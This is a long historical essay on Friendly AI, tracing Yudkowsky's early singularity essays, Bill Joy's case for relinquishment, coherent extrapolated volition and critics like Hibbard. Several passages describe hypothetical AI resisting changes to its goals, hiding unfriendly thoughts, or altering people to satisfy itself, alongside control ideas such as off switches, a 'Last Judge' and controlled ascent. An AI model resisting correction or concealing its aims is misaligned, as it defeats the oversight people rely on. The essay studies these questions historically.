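# Friendly AI as a Route to Utopia and the Case Against Halting AI

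## Friendly AI, proposals to give up AI, and what counts as the safe choice

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence whose makers have given it goals that are good for humanity. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds humans in practically every cognitive field. The people who took up the idea around 2000 wanted both protection from a dangerous machine and the good that a benevolent one could do for the world. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" in his usual quick summary of friendly behaviour.

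Anyone who thinks such a future is within reach has a reason to doubt that giving up AI is cautious. A world that never builds AI avoids one possible cause of extinction, but its people still get sick and die. According to this argument from forfeited benefits, giving up AI is not the safe choice because it forfeits an immense good. It is hard to establish whether this argument led the founders of AI safety to oppose halting AI, because they also had other reasons.

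### The vocabulary and the people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the same prospect at Oxford. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community doesn't qualify either because, as Bostrom pointed out, nobody can hold a conversation with it. The definition also allows for a superintelligence made of cultured brain tissue, but nearly everyone in the debate had a machine in mind.

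The singularity is the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world, for better or worse. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, built on I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought there might be scarier ones.

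Much of the hope came from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human minds. Bostrom's list of what a superintelligence would probably develop resembles a transhumanist programme. It includes an end to ageing, fine control over one's own moods, the revival of people in cryonic storage, and "uploading", or scanning a brain and running it as software.

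Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 to avoid confusion with Singularity University (MIRI, 2013). According to its own history, MIRI was founded to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. (Researchers now call an AI with the right goals "aligned", which covers much of what "Friendly" meant.) Today MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved that problem.

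Rudolf and Florence, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, trace the whole AI safety movement to Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list, where people were "discussing (and aiming for) an intelligence explosion". If they are right, the field began among people who wanted superintelligence, though it now mostly warns about it.

### Bill Joy's proposal

Bill Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, and software he wrote as a student had grown into the Berkeley version of Unix. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book about a utopia in which humans gain near immortality by merging with robots. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that reading it made him more uneasy and that he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

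Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products can copy themselves. A single engineered germ or tiny robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He thought the computing power for intelligent robots could exist by 2030. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable without succeeding, so he doubted that people would do better when designing robots that might replace them.

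Joy considered several alternatives. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might well follow those who left. Shields seemed to him at least as dangerous as the things they were supposed to stop. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had suggested an immune system of tiny machines for the whole biosphere, but Joy replied that it could attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant giving up the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge".

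Joy took the abandonment of biological weapons as his model. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, reasoning that they took enormous effort to create but very little to copy, and an international convention followed in 1972. Joy acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because governments had run the weapons programmes, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and no clear line separates dangerous work from profitable work. He therefore called for verification on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, and accepted that people would lose some privacy and firms some of their secrets. He also thought scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to blow the whistle.

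Joy questioned the value of success as well as its odds. He granted that the technologies held "untold promise", with treatments or even cures for most diseases, but wrote that near immortality was not the only possible utopian dream. The French writer Jacques Attali had described four (eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity), and Joy suspected that fraternity, which rests on altruism, was the better one to want.

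Replies came quickly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the transhumanist site Extropy.org in May 2000, called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic, and Kurzweil wrote his own reply.

Relinquishment in Joy's sense has no end date, unlike a pause. MIRI now demands a pause, though possibly a very long one. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* sets the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands it far better. Joy's critics were attacking relinquishment, so their objections may or may not work against a pause.

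### Friendly AI as a safeguard and as a goal

The Singularity Institute offered Friendly AI as its alternative to relinquishment, and a person can want it for quite different reasons.

One argument for Friendly AI assumes that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides. Vinge had already written that a law against it "merely assures that someone else" will get it first, and Yudkowsky made this the core of his reply to Joy. Joy wrote repeatedly that "we" must give these technologies up. Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" exists, and that if it did, it could end world hunger a lot more easily than it could give them up. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would bring AI within reach of noncompliant nations, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". On this view, Friendly AI is a safeguard to keep superintelligence from killing everyone when it arrives, and someone could want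 it while wishing that AI were impossible.

Viewing Friendly AI as a safeguard can justify building it quickly, even without any appeal to utopia. Yudkowsky compared two hypothetical policies. The first has a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of it. The second carries a certain 20% risk. People unwilling to accept any risk may prefer the first, although its total risk is 85.5%. Bostrom argued that a world that develops advanced nanotechnology first has to survive both that and superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence developed first could help with nanotechnology. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk. Both arguments assume that a ban would fail. Yudkowsky gave reasons for that assumption, but he chose the 5% figure for the example, and the first policy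 would be safer if the figure were much higher.

A Friendly superintelligence might be worth building even if nobody else were about to build one of any kind. Yudkowsky wrote that the good consequences of success could be "arbitrarily large", and Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. Someone who sees Friendly AI as a goal for these reasons would object to relinquishment even if inspections could enforce it, because a ban that worked perfectly would permanently deny everyone these benefits.

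Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) combined these reasons in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which answers Joy by name in a few lines. They wrote that a well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases, avert nuclear risks and make lives richer. They added that the prospect of those benefits, along with the competitive advantages of AI, would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. The benefits were therefore both a reason to want AI and a reason to expect that others would evade a ban. It is unclear from the passage alone which consideration mattered more to them.

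### How the size of the prize changes the choice

A simple calculation helps to separate the reasons. The illustration and its figures are this report's own, not these authors'. Let human extinction be worth 0 and a world that never builds superintelligence be worth 1. Let success be worth *U* and let *p* be the chance of success, with extinction as the only other result. Building is then worth *pU* on average, so it beats relinquishment when *pU* exceeds 1. If success would make the world twice as good (*U* = 2), the chance of success must be above 50% for building to be the better choice. If success would make the world a hundred times as good, a chance above 1% is enough.

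By that second answer, a gamble that kills everyone 98 times in 100 is worth taking, which ought to make people nervous. Anyone who objects has to deny that the prize is so large or that averages are the right guide when every life is at stake. Joy's doubts about immortality were, in effect, doubts about *U*.

The calculation changes if a ban would not hold. If others will build the machine anyway, whoever builds it first determines the outcome, and the others' chance of success is *r*, then staying out is worth *rU*. Building is better whenever *p* is greater than *r*, whatever the size of *U*. This is the safeguard reading in symbols, and it supports the same choice whether a person expects paradise or a modest improvement.

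Another option is to wait and build later. Suppose that a pause for research would raise the chance of success from 50% to 80% but reduce the prize by some fraction *c*, for instance because people die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom later estimated the losses from delay. Waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *c*) × *U*, and building now is worth 0.5 × *U*. Waiting is better unless it reduces the prize by more than 37.5%, again for any *U*.

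| Option | Value if *U* = 2 | Value if *U* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquish for good | 1 | 1 |
| Build now, 50% chance of success | 1 | 50 |
| Wait at no cost, then build with an 80% chance | 1.6 | 80 |
| Wait at a cost of 37.5% of the prize, then build with an 80% chance | 1 | 50 |

A large prize therefore counts heavily against relinquishment, but not necessarily against a pause. It can count against a pause that might never end. With *U* at 100, building now is better than a pause with no other drawbacks if the pause has more than about a 38% chance of becoming permanent. With *U* at 2, that risk is no reason to build now, because building now at even odds is worth no more than giving up AI for good.

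All of this assumes that waiting raises the chance of success, but the Singularity Institute expected the reverse. Its introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) argued that growing computing power makes AI easier to create without making Friendliness any easier, so waiting too long would be unwise. If that is right, a pause lowers *p*, and waiting is the worse choice however large or small the prize is, so this objection to delay doesn't depend on the promise of utopia.

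The hope for a better world may have caused an author's refusal to halt AI, or it may only have accompanied a refusal that rested on other grounds, such as the belief that a ban must fail. If the refusal rested on that belief, the author should soften on deciding that a ban could hold, however bright the future he still hopes for. An author who refused because he wanted that future should object even to a ban that would hold. Support for a pause is weak evidence of either motive, since someone who badly wants the better world but has lost faith in the current odds of reaching it has good reason to ask for a pause. An author's view on giving up superintelligence permanently, if everyone else did too, is stronger evidence.

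## Yudkowsky's early essays: the singularity as a goal before it was a danger (1996–2001)

Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence for several years before he started working on how to make it safe. His essays from those years are useful evidence of his motives, because at first he had no safety programme that could explain his hurry to build it.

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he put *Staring into the Singularity* online. In *Sites*, a short announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) described the essay as an attempt to make clear how incomprehensible any being smarter than a human would be. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

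He got the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading Vinge's remark that extrapolation breaks down at the singularity and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. The essay followed a few months later. It's odd to hurry towards something nobody can foresee, and the announcement even called it futile to discuss life afterwards. The word "interim" suggests that he may have expected smarter minds to find the real meaning of life, so that creating them was the sensible thing to do in the meantime.

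The essay opens with an argument about speed, which Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs as capable as human researchers take over the work of improving computers, and run on the computers they improve, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, an unlimited number of doublings fits into the four years after AIs match humans. Yudkowsky put in estimates for computers and the human brain, got the year 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

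The sum is four years only if progress depends solely on the speed of thought. If manufacturing and testing each generation of chips takes at least three months, the doublings can't come more often than every three months, though that would still be extraordinarily fast. The arithmetic is also irrelevant to whether such machines would be good for anyone, so he needed another reason to wish for an earlier date.

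### What the singularity was for

By the start of 2000, Yudkowsky had a plan for reaching the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) worked out the technologies and resources needed and proposed an institution to pursue the goal. His announcement in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave a target date of 2010 if work began soon. The Singularity Institute opened that July, and he soon considered much of the plan obsolete.

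In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and works to that end". Merely expecting the singularity was not enough. He graded the effort at 25% for helping when a chance came up, 50% for looking for chances and 80% for planning and creating them. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share everyone else's fate, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind.

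Under the heading "Apotheosis" he described what he called "the true Utopia", in which every human being would live for ever and grow without limit in mind and strength of personality. He told unhappy readers that someone was working to end all their troubles, but said this could never be a promise. He wrote that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for their atoms.

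Yudkowsky wrote that even if people knew any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". He thought dying to bring about a superior successor was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He found this prospect much less attractive than apotheosis, but his willingness to defend it shows that he valued superintelligence for more than its benefits to people, so the argument from forfeited benefits doesn't fully explain why he wanted it.

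### Why a smarter mind would know what is right

Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality". He reasoned, roughly, that moral choices are decisions and people make decisions by thinking. A Neanderthal, in his view, could not have followed a modern argument about ethics. He believed that he himself would get everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that at least as many fundamental arguments remained for someone to discover. He concluded that if humanity is too young to know how it should choose, it should create a mind that can find out, and he gave this as his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian.

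On this view, the builders have to make the machine intelligent enough to find the right values itself, so they don't have to choose them, and delay only postpones that discovery.

The view also assumes that there is a correct morality to discover, that a mind that discovers it will act on it, and that the result will be good for people. The second assumption can fail, since a thief can understand why stealing is wrong and still steal. Yudkowsky recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and that this would take the form of kindness and love. By April 2001, when he revised the *Principles*, he rated the link between intelligence and ethics "probably true" and the kindness "unknown". He accepted that superintelligences might destroy humanity and be right to do so.

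In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on how an AI might work out what humanity would want, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked". The blunder led him to think he could get a Friendly AI by building a powerful self-improving process and waving it "cheerily on its way". He was so uncomfortable with the question of what such a machine would value that he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty.

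Yudkowsky turned twenty in September 1999, so the blunder covers the first version of *Staring into the Singularity*, and he recognised it at about the time he was writing the *Principles*. This may explain why, in the *Principles*, he still hopes that the ultimate good will turn out to be an apotheosis but remarks that the invention of Friendly AI has complicated things. Some of the doubts may date from the 2001 revision. Memories of teenage reasoning are imperfect evidence, and Yudkowsky admitted that he sometimes couldn't guess what his younger self had been thinking. But the *Principles* already mention the old certainty in the past tense, three years before the 2004 paper, so he did not invent the story afterwards.

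### Friendliness becomes a design requirement

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky no longer assumed that intelligence would give an AI good intentions. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so an AI would not develop it merely by becoming intelligent. But intelligence would not make the AI benevolent either, so its makers had to give it a goal system that made it want to be Friendly.

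He divided the work into three problems. "Content" is getting a particular moral decision right, "acquisition" is building an AI that can learn to make such decisions, and "structure" is building one that wants to learn. Greater intelligence helps with the learning, he wrote, "if the AI wants to acquire Friendliness". That condition is the main change from his earlier view. He still expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to do better at ethics than its programmers. He thought a perfect Friendly AI would act well even if all of them had misunderstood what acting well meant, provided they had first made it care about acting well.

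Yudkowsky recalled in 2004 that after recognising the problem, he first asked what would happen if the programmers got it wrong on their first try. A self-modifying AI with a fixed goal would resist any attempt to change that goal, since the change would make the AI less likely to achieve it. He therefore looked for a goal system that people could keep correcting as the AI rewrote itself.

Yudkowsky took the danger seriously in 2001. He told designers to assume that an AI might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it could probably hide unfriendly thoughts, and that even one unrecoverable error would be unacceptable. He wanted them to "oversolve" the problem, leaving plenty of safety margin. Read alone, these passages could suggest that he opposed building superintelligence.

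Yet Yudkowsky carried the apotheosis passage over from the *Principles* almost word for word, adding that the new world must respect individual rights. He also described in more detail how that world might begin, with a Friendly superintelligence offering everyone a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an uploaded mind with a six-billionth share of the solar system. He still wanted the same future, but now considered safety a condition of reaching it.

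He also expected Friendliness to take relatively little work. He predicted that even a project racing for the singularity would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. If that had been right, safety would hardly have slowed anyone down, and he would have had little reason to ask for a halt. This estimate may explain his position in 2001 just as well as his hopes do.

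One of Yudkowsky's safety features was a "controlled ascent", in which an AI slows its own improvement when its programmers can't keep up. In his example, the AI stops pursuing growth and calls them after 50,000 unwatched improvements, and suspends itself if it passes 51,000. But he wanted any such ascent to be fast, because a slow one could let a project that ignored Friendliness take the lead.

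### Deaths, rivals and the case for hurrying

Both kinds of argument for haste appear in the *Principles*. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. But he presented creating the singularity "as fast as possible" as humanity's best chance of survival. He argued that someone would eventually build a greater intelligence whatever safeguards existed. Before then, someone might build a superweapon, most likely with nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short war across the whole planet. He wanted superintelligence to come before such a weapon because it could at least have a conscience.

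Yudkowsky saw no point in putting the singularity off until a later generation, even if that were possible. He argued that delay would leave humanity with the same options and condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to reach the apotheosis. He added that the coercion needed for a long delay would drive the key technologies into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

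This passage is the best evidence in the early essays that Yudkowsky opposed delay partly because of the benefits he hoped for. Fear of rivals is not much reason to oppose a delay that can hold, but he still objected to one. The passage is weaker evidence about his view of relinquishment, because he never granted that people could give up superintelligence permanently. He thought that someone would build it within a thousand years, and that even evolution would produce it in a million.

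The daily death toll alone doesn't justify haste. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, or roughly 0.9% of the six billion then alive. Even someone who counts only those six billion, and counts each death equally, should accept the delay if it lowers the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone by more than about one percentage point. Yudkowsky's case against delay therefore depended on his other claim, that delay would not make the outcome any safer.

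He also opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, even though he expected it to cause a catastrophic war. He thought a ban in the democracies would leave its development to rogue states and terrorists. He also feared that technologists who tried to suppress one another's work would all lose, since some nanotechnology enthusiasts were just as sure that AI would exterminate humanity. He did not trust himself to know which research was dispensable, and compared suppression to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". Finally, he warned that a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws against AI, which was an objection only because he wanted AI to be developed.

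The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* is much more one-sided. In it, Yudkowsky gave three reasons against slowing down, and the daily deaths are not among them. He argued that cheaper computing would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly, a point also made in the institute's introductory article. Like Bostrom, he wanted AI to come before nanotechnology so it could help with the dangers. He also thought public misinformation might well peak at the worst possible time.

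He distrusted regulation for related reasons. He expected Congress to demand supposedly unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such rules would not work. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that would both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. In his reply to Joy, he argued that an outright ban would give the lead to whoever ignored it. His alternative was "selective support", which meant picking the technology one wants to come first and speeding it up.

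Yudkowsky's published case for speed therefore rests more on the fear of rivals and other technologies, and by 2001 it rests almost entirely on that fear. This doesn't prove that fear motivated him more. A writer trying to persuade AI researchers has good reason to lead with dangers they share, and the apotheosis he described in the same document would have been worth pursuing even without rivals.

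In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky later asked why he had not called for a stop after noticing the problem of Friendly AI. He thought he might have flinched from slowing his progress towards a singularity that had seemed "so right and so necessary". He gave more weight to his reluctance to admit that he wasn't ready to start coding. Above all, he wrote, he had not realised on a gut level that nature was allowed to kill him.

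## Coherent extrapolated volition (2004): asking what humanity would want

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky concentrated on how to build an AI that wants to be Friendly and said less about what it should do. He took up that question in the essay *Collective Volition*, and Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) carried his announcement of it. He joked that if he heard no objections before the singularity, he would assume all of humanity agreed and go ahead.

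The essay became the paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). Under this proposal, a superintelligence would first work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown wiser together, then act only where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky argued against designers giving an AI a short list of moral principles. People have hundreds of drives, so an AI that served ten of them perfectly would ignore all the others, and might keep everyone safe but take away their freedom. The designers might also pick the wrong ten, and he had seen no proposal that allowed for that. Four years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still insisted that programmers should not build in whatever they favoured, such as libertarianism or socialism.

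### What a volition is

In Yudkowsky's basic example, one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

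The example is easy because the Fred who knows about the diamond is almost the same person as the Fred who doesn't. Yudkowsky then made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asked what code Fred would want a Friendly AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might become any of several different people along the way. Yet even without that education, Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

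Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far anyone can trust such a guess:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has some spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You are muddled if you would refuse the banana when you had it and complain when you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you now. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education, after which the answer would look obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

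Yudkowsky warned people not to extrapolate one another's volition. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept their answer, because people guess badly at what others would want and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. He thought a very powerful machine needed different precautions, since one that carried out every careless wish to the letter could kill the person who made the wish.

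### The clauses of the definition

The definition lists eight conditions, beginning with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Four describe how to idealise people, two concern which of the resulting wishes to act on, and two let people's wishes change the procedure.

- *Knew more* corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the diamond.
- *Thought faster* also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.
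- *Were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that people disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that he is protecting others, but he is really acting out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- *Had grown up farther together* means that the AI has to predict how people would influence one another, and not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.
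- *Where the extrapolation converges* tells the AI to leave options open wherever the answer depends on choices that humanity hasn't made yet.
- *Where our wishes cohere* concerns agreement between people. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number who share it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity can lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.
- *Extrapolated as we wish* leaves out any desire that a person would not want the AI to count.
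- *Interpreted as we wish* allows the AI to rewrite the procedure or replace it altogether.

Readers on the SL4 mailing list took CEV to be information about human wishes that a separate AI would try to satisfy. In *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied that the AI should approximate what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, which is a broader question than what it would want. People don't rank all outcomes on one consistent scale, so he didn't want to assume that their idealised selves would. He also pointed out that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying people could succeed by altering them until they were easy to satisfy.

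Yudkowsky justified including everyone's wishes with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to extrapolate the whole world's wishes as well as their own. They would give an atheist like him the same advice, so he followed it himself. He also hoped that including everyone would give people less reason to fight over the AI. A reader of his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, objected on the page that giving everyone an equal share would drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project would need.

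### Why a veto needs less agreement

Under the original rules in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition," the AI needs less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky's reasoning was that a mistaken veto usually does less harm than a mistaken command. Forbidding one of a hundred possible futures leaves ninety-nine open, while insisting on one rules out all the others.

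Distance matters for a similar reason. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far wiser future selves would set enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Future selves whom nobody understands may warn people off a course they would regret, but people need much more reason to trust them before letting them choose the course.

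### Failing visibly, the Last Judge and the off switch

Spread and muddle can make a question impossible to answer. In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, a young Friendly AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the whole attempt has to "fail visibly and safely".

The procedure might also work exactly as designed and still produce something terrible. The programmers could check the predicted outcome before letting the AI act on it, but Yudkowsky doubted that people in the past should have a veto over the future. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would find much of it revolting, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expected any really good future to include something that would horrify people today.

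Yudkowsky's compromise was a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and answer only 1 or 0. This would let the judge stop a catastrophe without being able to redesign the future. To enforce the limit physically, the Arbital account suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else. In 2004 Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a Last Judge would be necessary, and he left the question to a theory of Friendly AI that did not yet exist.

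Yudkowsky held that the programmers could also stop a running CEV, but that tinkering with it would amount to taking over the world: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After stopping it, they could try another version, up to about three in all. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or roughly 1.6, bits of influence over the future. He thought a team that needed more attempts was incompetent. Eventually, the programmers would have to make a last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion.

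The project controls all of these checks. The rest of humanity takes part only through the AI's estimate of what humanity would decide, and someone who objects today has no way to switch the AI off.

### A procedure or a picture of a good world

The paper describes CEV in two ways. As an "initial dynamic", it is a starting procedure for asking humanity what should come next. The answer might be another superintelligence, a legislature or a constitution, and it might not involve a Friendly AI. As a "Nice Place To Live", it is a world where people might spend some time. It would have a few background rules that work like laws of nature and are simple enough for everyone to learn, and it would leave the details of life to its inhabitants.

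Yudkowsky admitted that he had conflated the two when he wrote the essay and noticed only two days later. He left the mistake in and added a correction. He explained that rules for a pleasant world are guesses and may be hard to remove once programmers build them in. For the same reason, he refused to start with an AI that grants each individual's wishes separately. Humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back.

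With the correction, Yudkowsky also began counting the rules about vetoes among the guesses about a Nice Place to Live, because requiring near-unanimity for every big change might trap humanity in the programmers' first attempt. He would keep the rules in the initial dynamic only if they didn't have that effect. They are therefore an optional part of CEV, even though they look like its main protection against a bold mistake.

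A procedure for asking people what they want is compatible with wanting AI mainly for protection, whereas a picture of a good world suggests that the appeal was the world itself. Some passages support the second reading, such as Yudkowsky's statement that "Friendliness is the end; FAI theory is the means" (FAI stands for Friendly AI). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a purely protective machine has a purpose, and he was only distinguishing the machine's purpose from its engineering, as one might distinguish flying to London from explaining a Boeing 747.

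His list of what was at stake is better evidence that he wanted more than protection from extinction. Besides the six billion people then alive, he valued a future of perhaps octillions of lives in which "stars and galaxies become our cities". He gave ageing as an example of the present world's background rules, and called it the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. He also discussed the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots keep everyone alive and free of pain but care nothing for liberty, and wrote that in such a world "the future of humankind is lost."

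Still, in these passages he feared that a badly chosen AI would spoil the future. He did not mention the possibility that humanity would lose that future by declining to build one, so the passages show how highly he valued it, but not that this led him to reject a halt.

Other passages describe much more modest help. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to apply "emergency first aid to human civilization" and leave humanity's work to humanity. He imagined CEV as a breathing space for people to grow up before they voted directly. He never listed what the first aid would include, so it could still improve people's lives enormously, perhaps by curing ageing, but it would not extend to designing utopia on their behalf.

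He also tried to stop his followers from speculating about the results. He compared arguing over the AI's values to planning the victory party before there was any prospect of winning the battle. On the SL4 list, he ruled that anyone who wanted to speculate about what CEV would decide had to donate to the Singularity Institute first. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of speculation, $50 a month, $200 a year, and $1,000 covered the donor until the singularity. Technical discussion and criticism required no donation.

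The fees show that Yudkowsky put the engineering first, but they are consistent with his caring about the better world, since he would not have needed to charge people for daydreaming about it if the idea tempted no one. The evidence suggests that he wanted both protection and a far better future, and that by 2004 he considered talk about that future a hazard to the work.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about not building it

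Yudkowsky told programmers that they could say no until the final launch, and humanity would be "no worse off than before". Read by itself, the sentence makes abstaining look safe, which contradicts the argument from forfeited benefits.

But he believed that humanity was already in terrible danger. In the same paper he described the Earth as "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". He meant that somebody would train an AI to make people smile, and it would fill the solar system with molecular smiles. He thought any one careless project was unlikely to succeed, but there were plenty of them, and computing power kept getting cheaper. An outcome that left humanity no worse off than before would therefore still leave it waiting for one of them to succeed.

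If the programmers said no, he wanted them to try extrapolating someone else, such as an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism. He would rather face accusations of rigging the result than "give up and let humanity perish".

Yudkowsky was thus reasoning about a world in which no ban would hold, where the case for building AI doesn't depend on how good the outcome could be. When he considered handing humanity to a godlike AI, or discovering later that he had wrongly denied people a libertarian paradise, he consoled himself that either would be better than being dead. He did not compare them with an ordinary human future without superintelligence, because he didn't think one was available. The paper therefore doesn't show how he would have judged a ban that everyone obeyed.

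In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition," Yudkowsky accepted one kind of relinquishment. If extrapolated humanity did not want its volition put into effect, the AI would replace itself with something people did want, or shut down, even if that meant losing the better world. But this could happen only after someone had built a superintelligence, and the decision would rest on its prediction of what wiser versions of people would want.

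### Hibbard's criticism

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had been arguing with the Singularity Institute since 2003. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, asked what would happen if the AI failed to extrapolate humanity's wishes and shut itself down. The shutdown would protect people from CEV, but not from a superintelligence that others could still build in some other way.

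The objection is sound if the AI fails because it finds no coherent wishes. If it does find some, people might ask it to become something that only stops dangerous AIs, and Yudkowsky's rules would allow that. His plan would still work only if his side finished first. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a small institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. He added that the government would take over any project that came close. He wrote that it had done something similar in 1977, when George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, tried to patent an encryption device.

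Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI instead. On his web page *SIAI critique*, he links to a draft of an enforceable regulation for safe AI, which he wrote at the institute's request, and complains of the institute's contempt for the democratic process. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) had told him that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that this made it dangerous. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked who other than governments could enforce its design.

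Yet in his 2005 critique, Hibbard predicted that anyone who campaigned to prevent others from building AI would very likely lose, because voters would get enormous benefits from increasingly intelligent machines. Yudkowsky and Shulman made a similar point about treaties in 2010.

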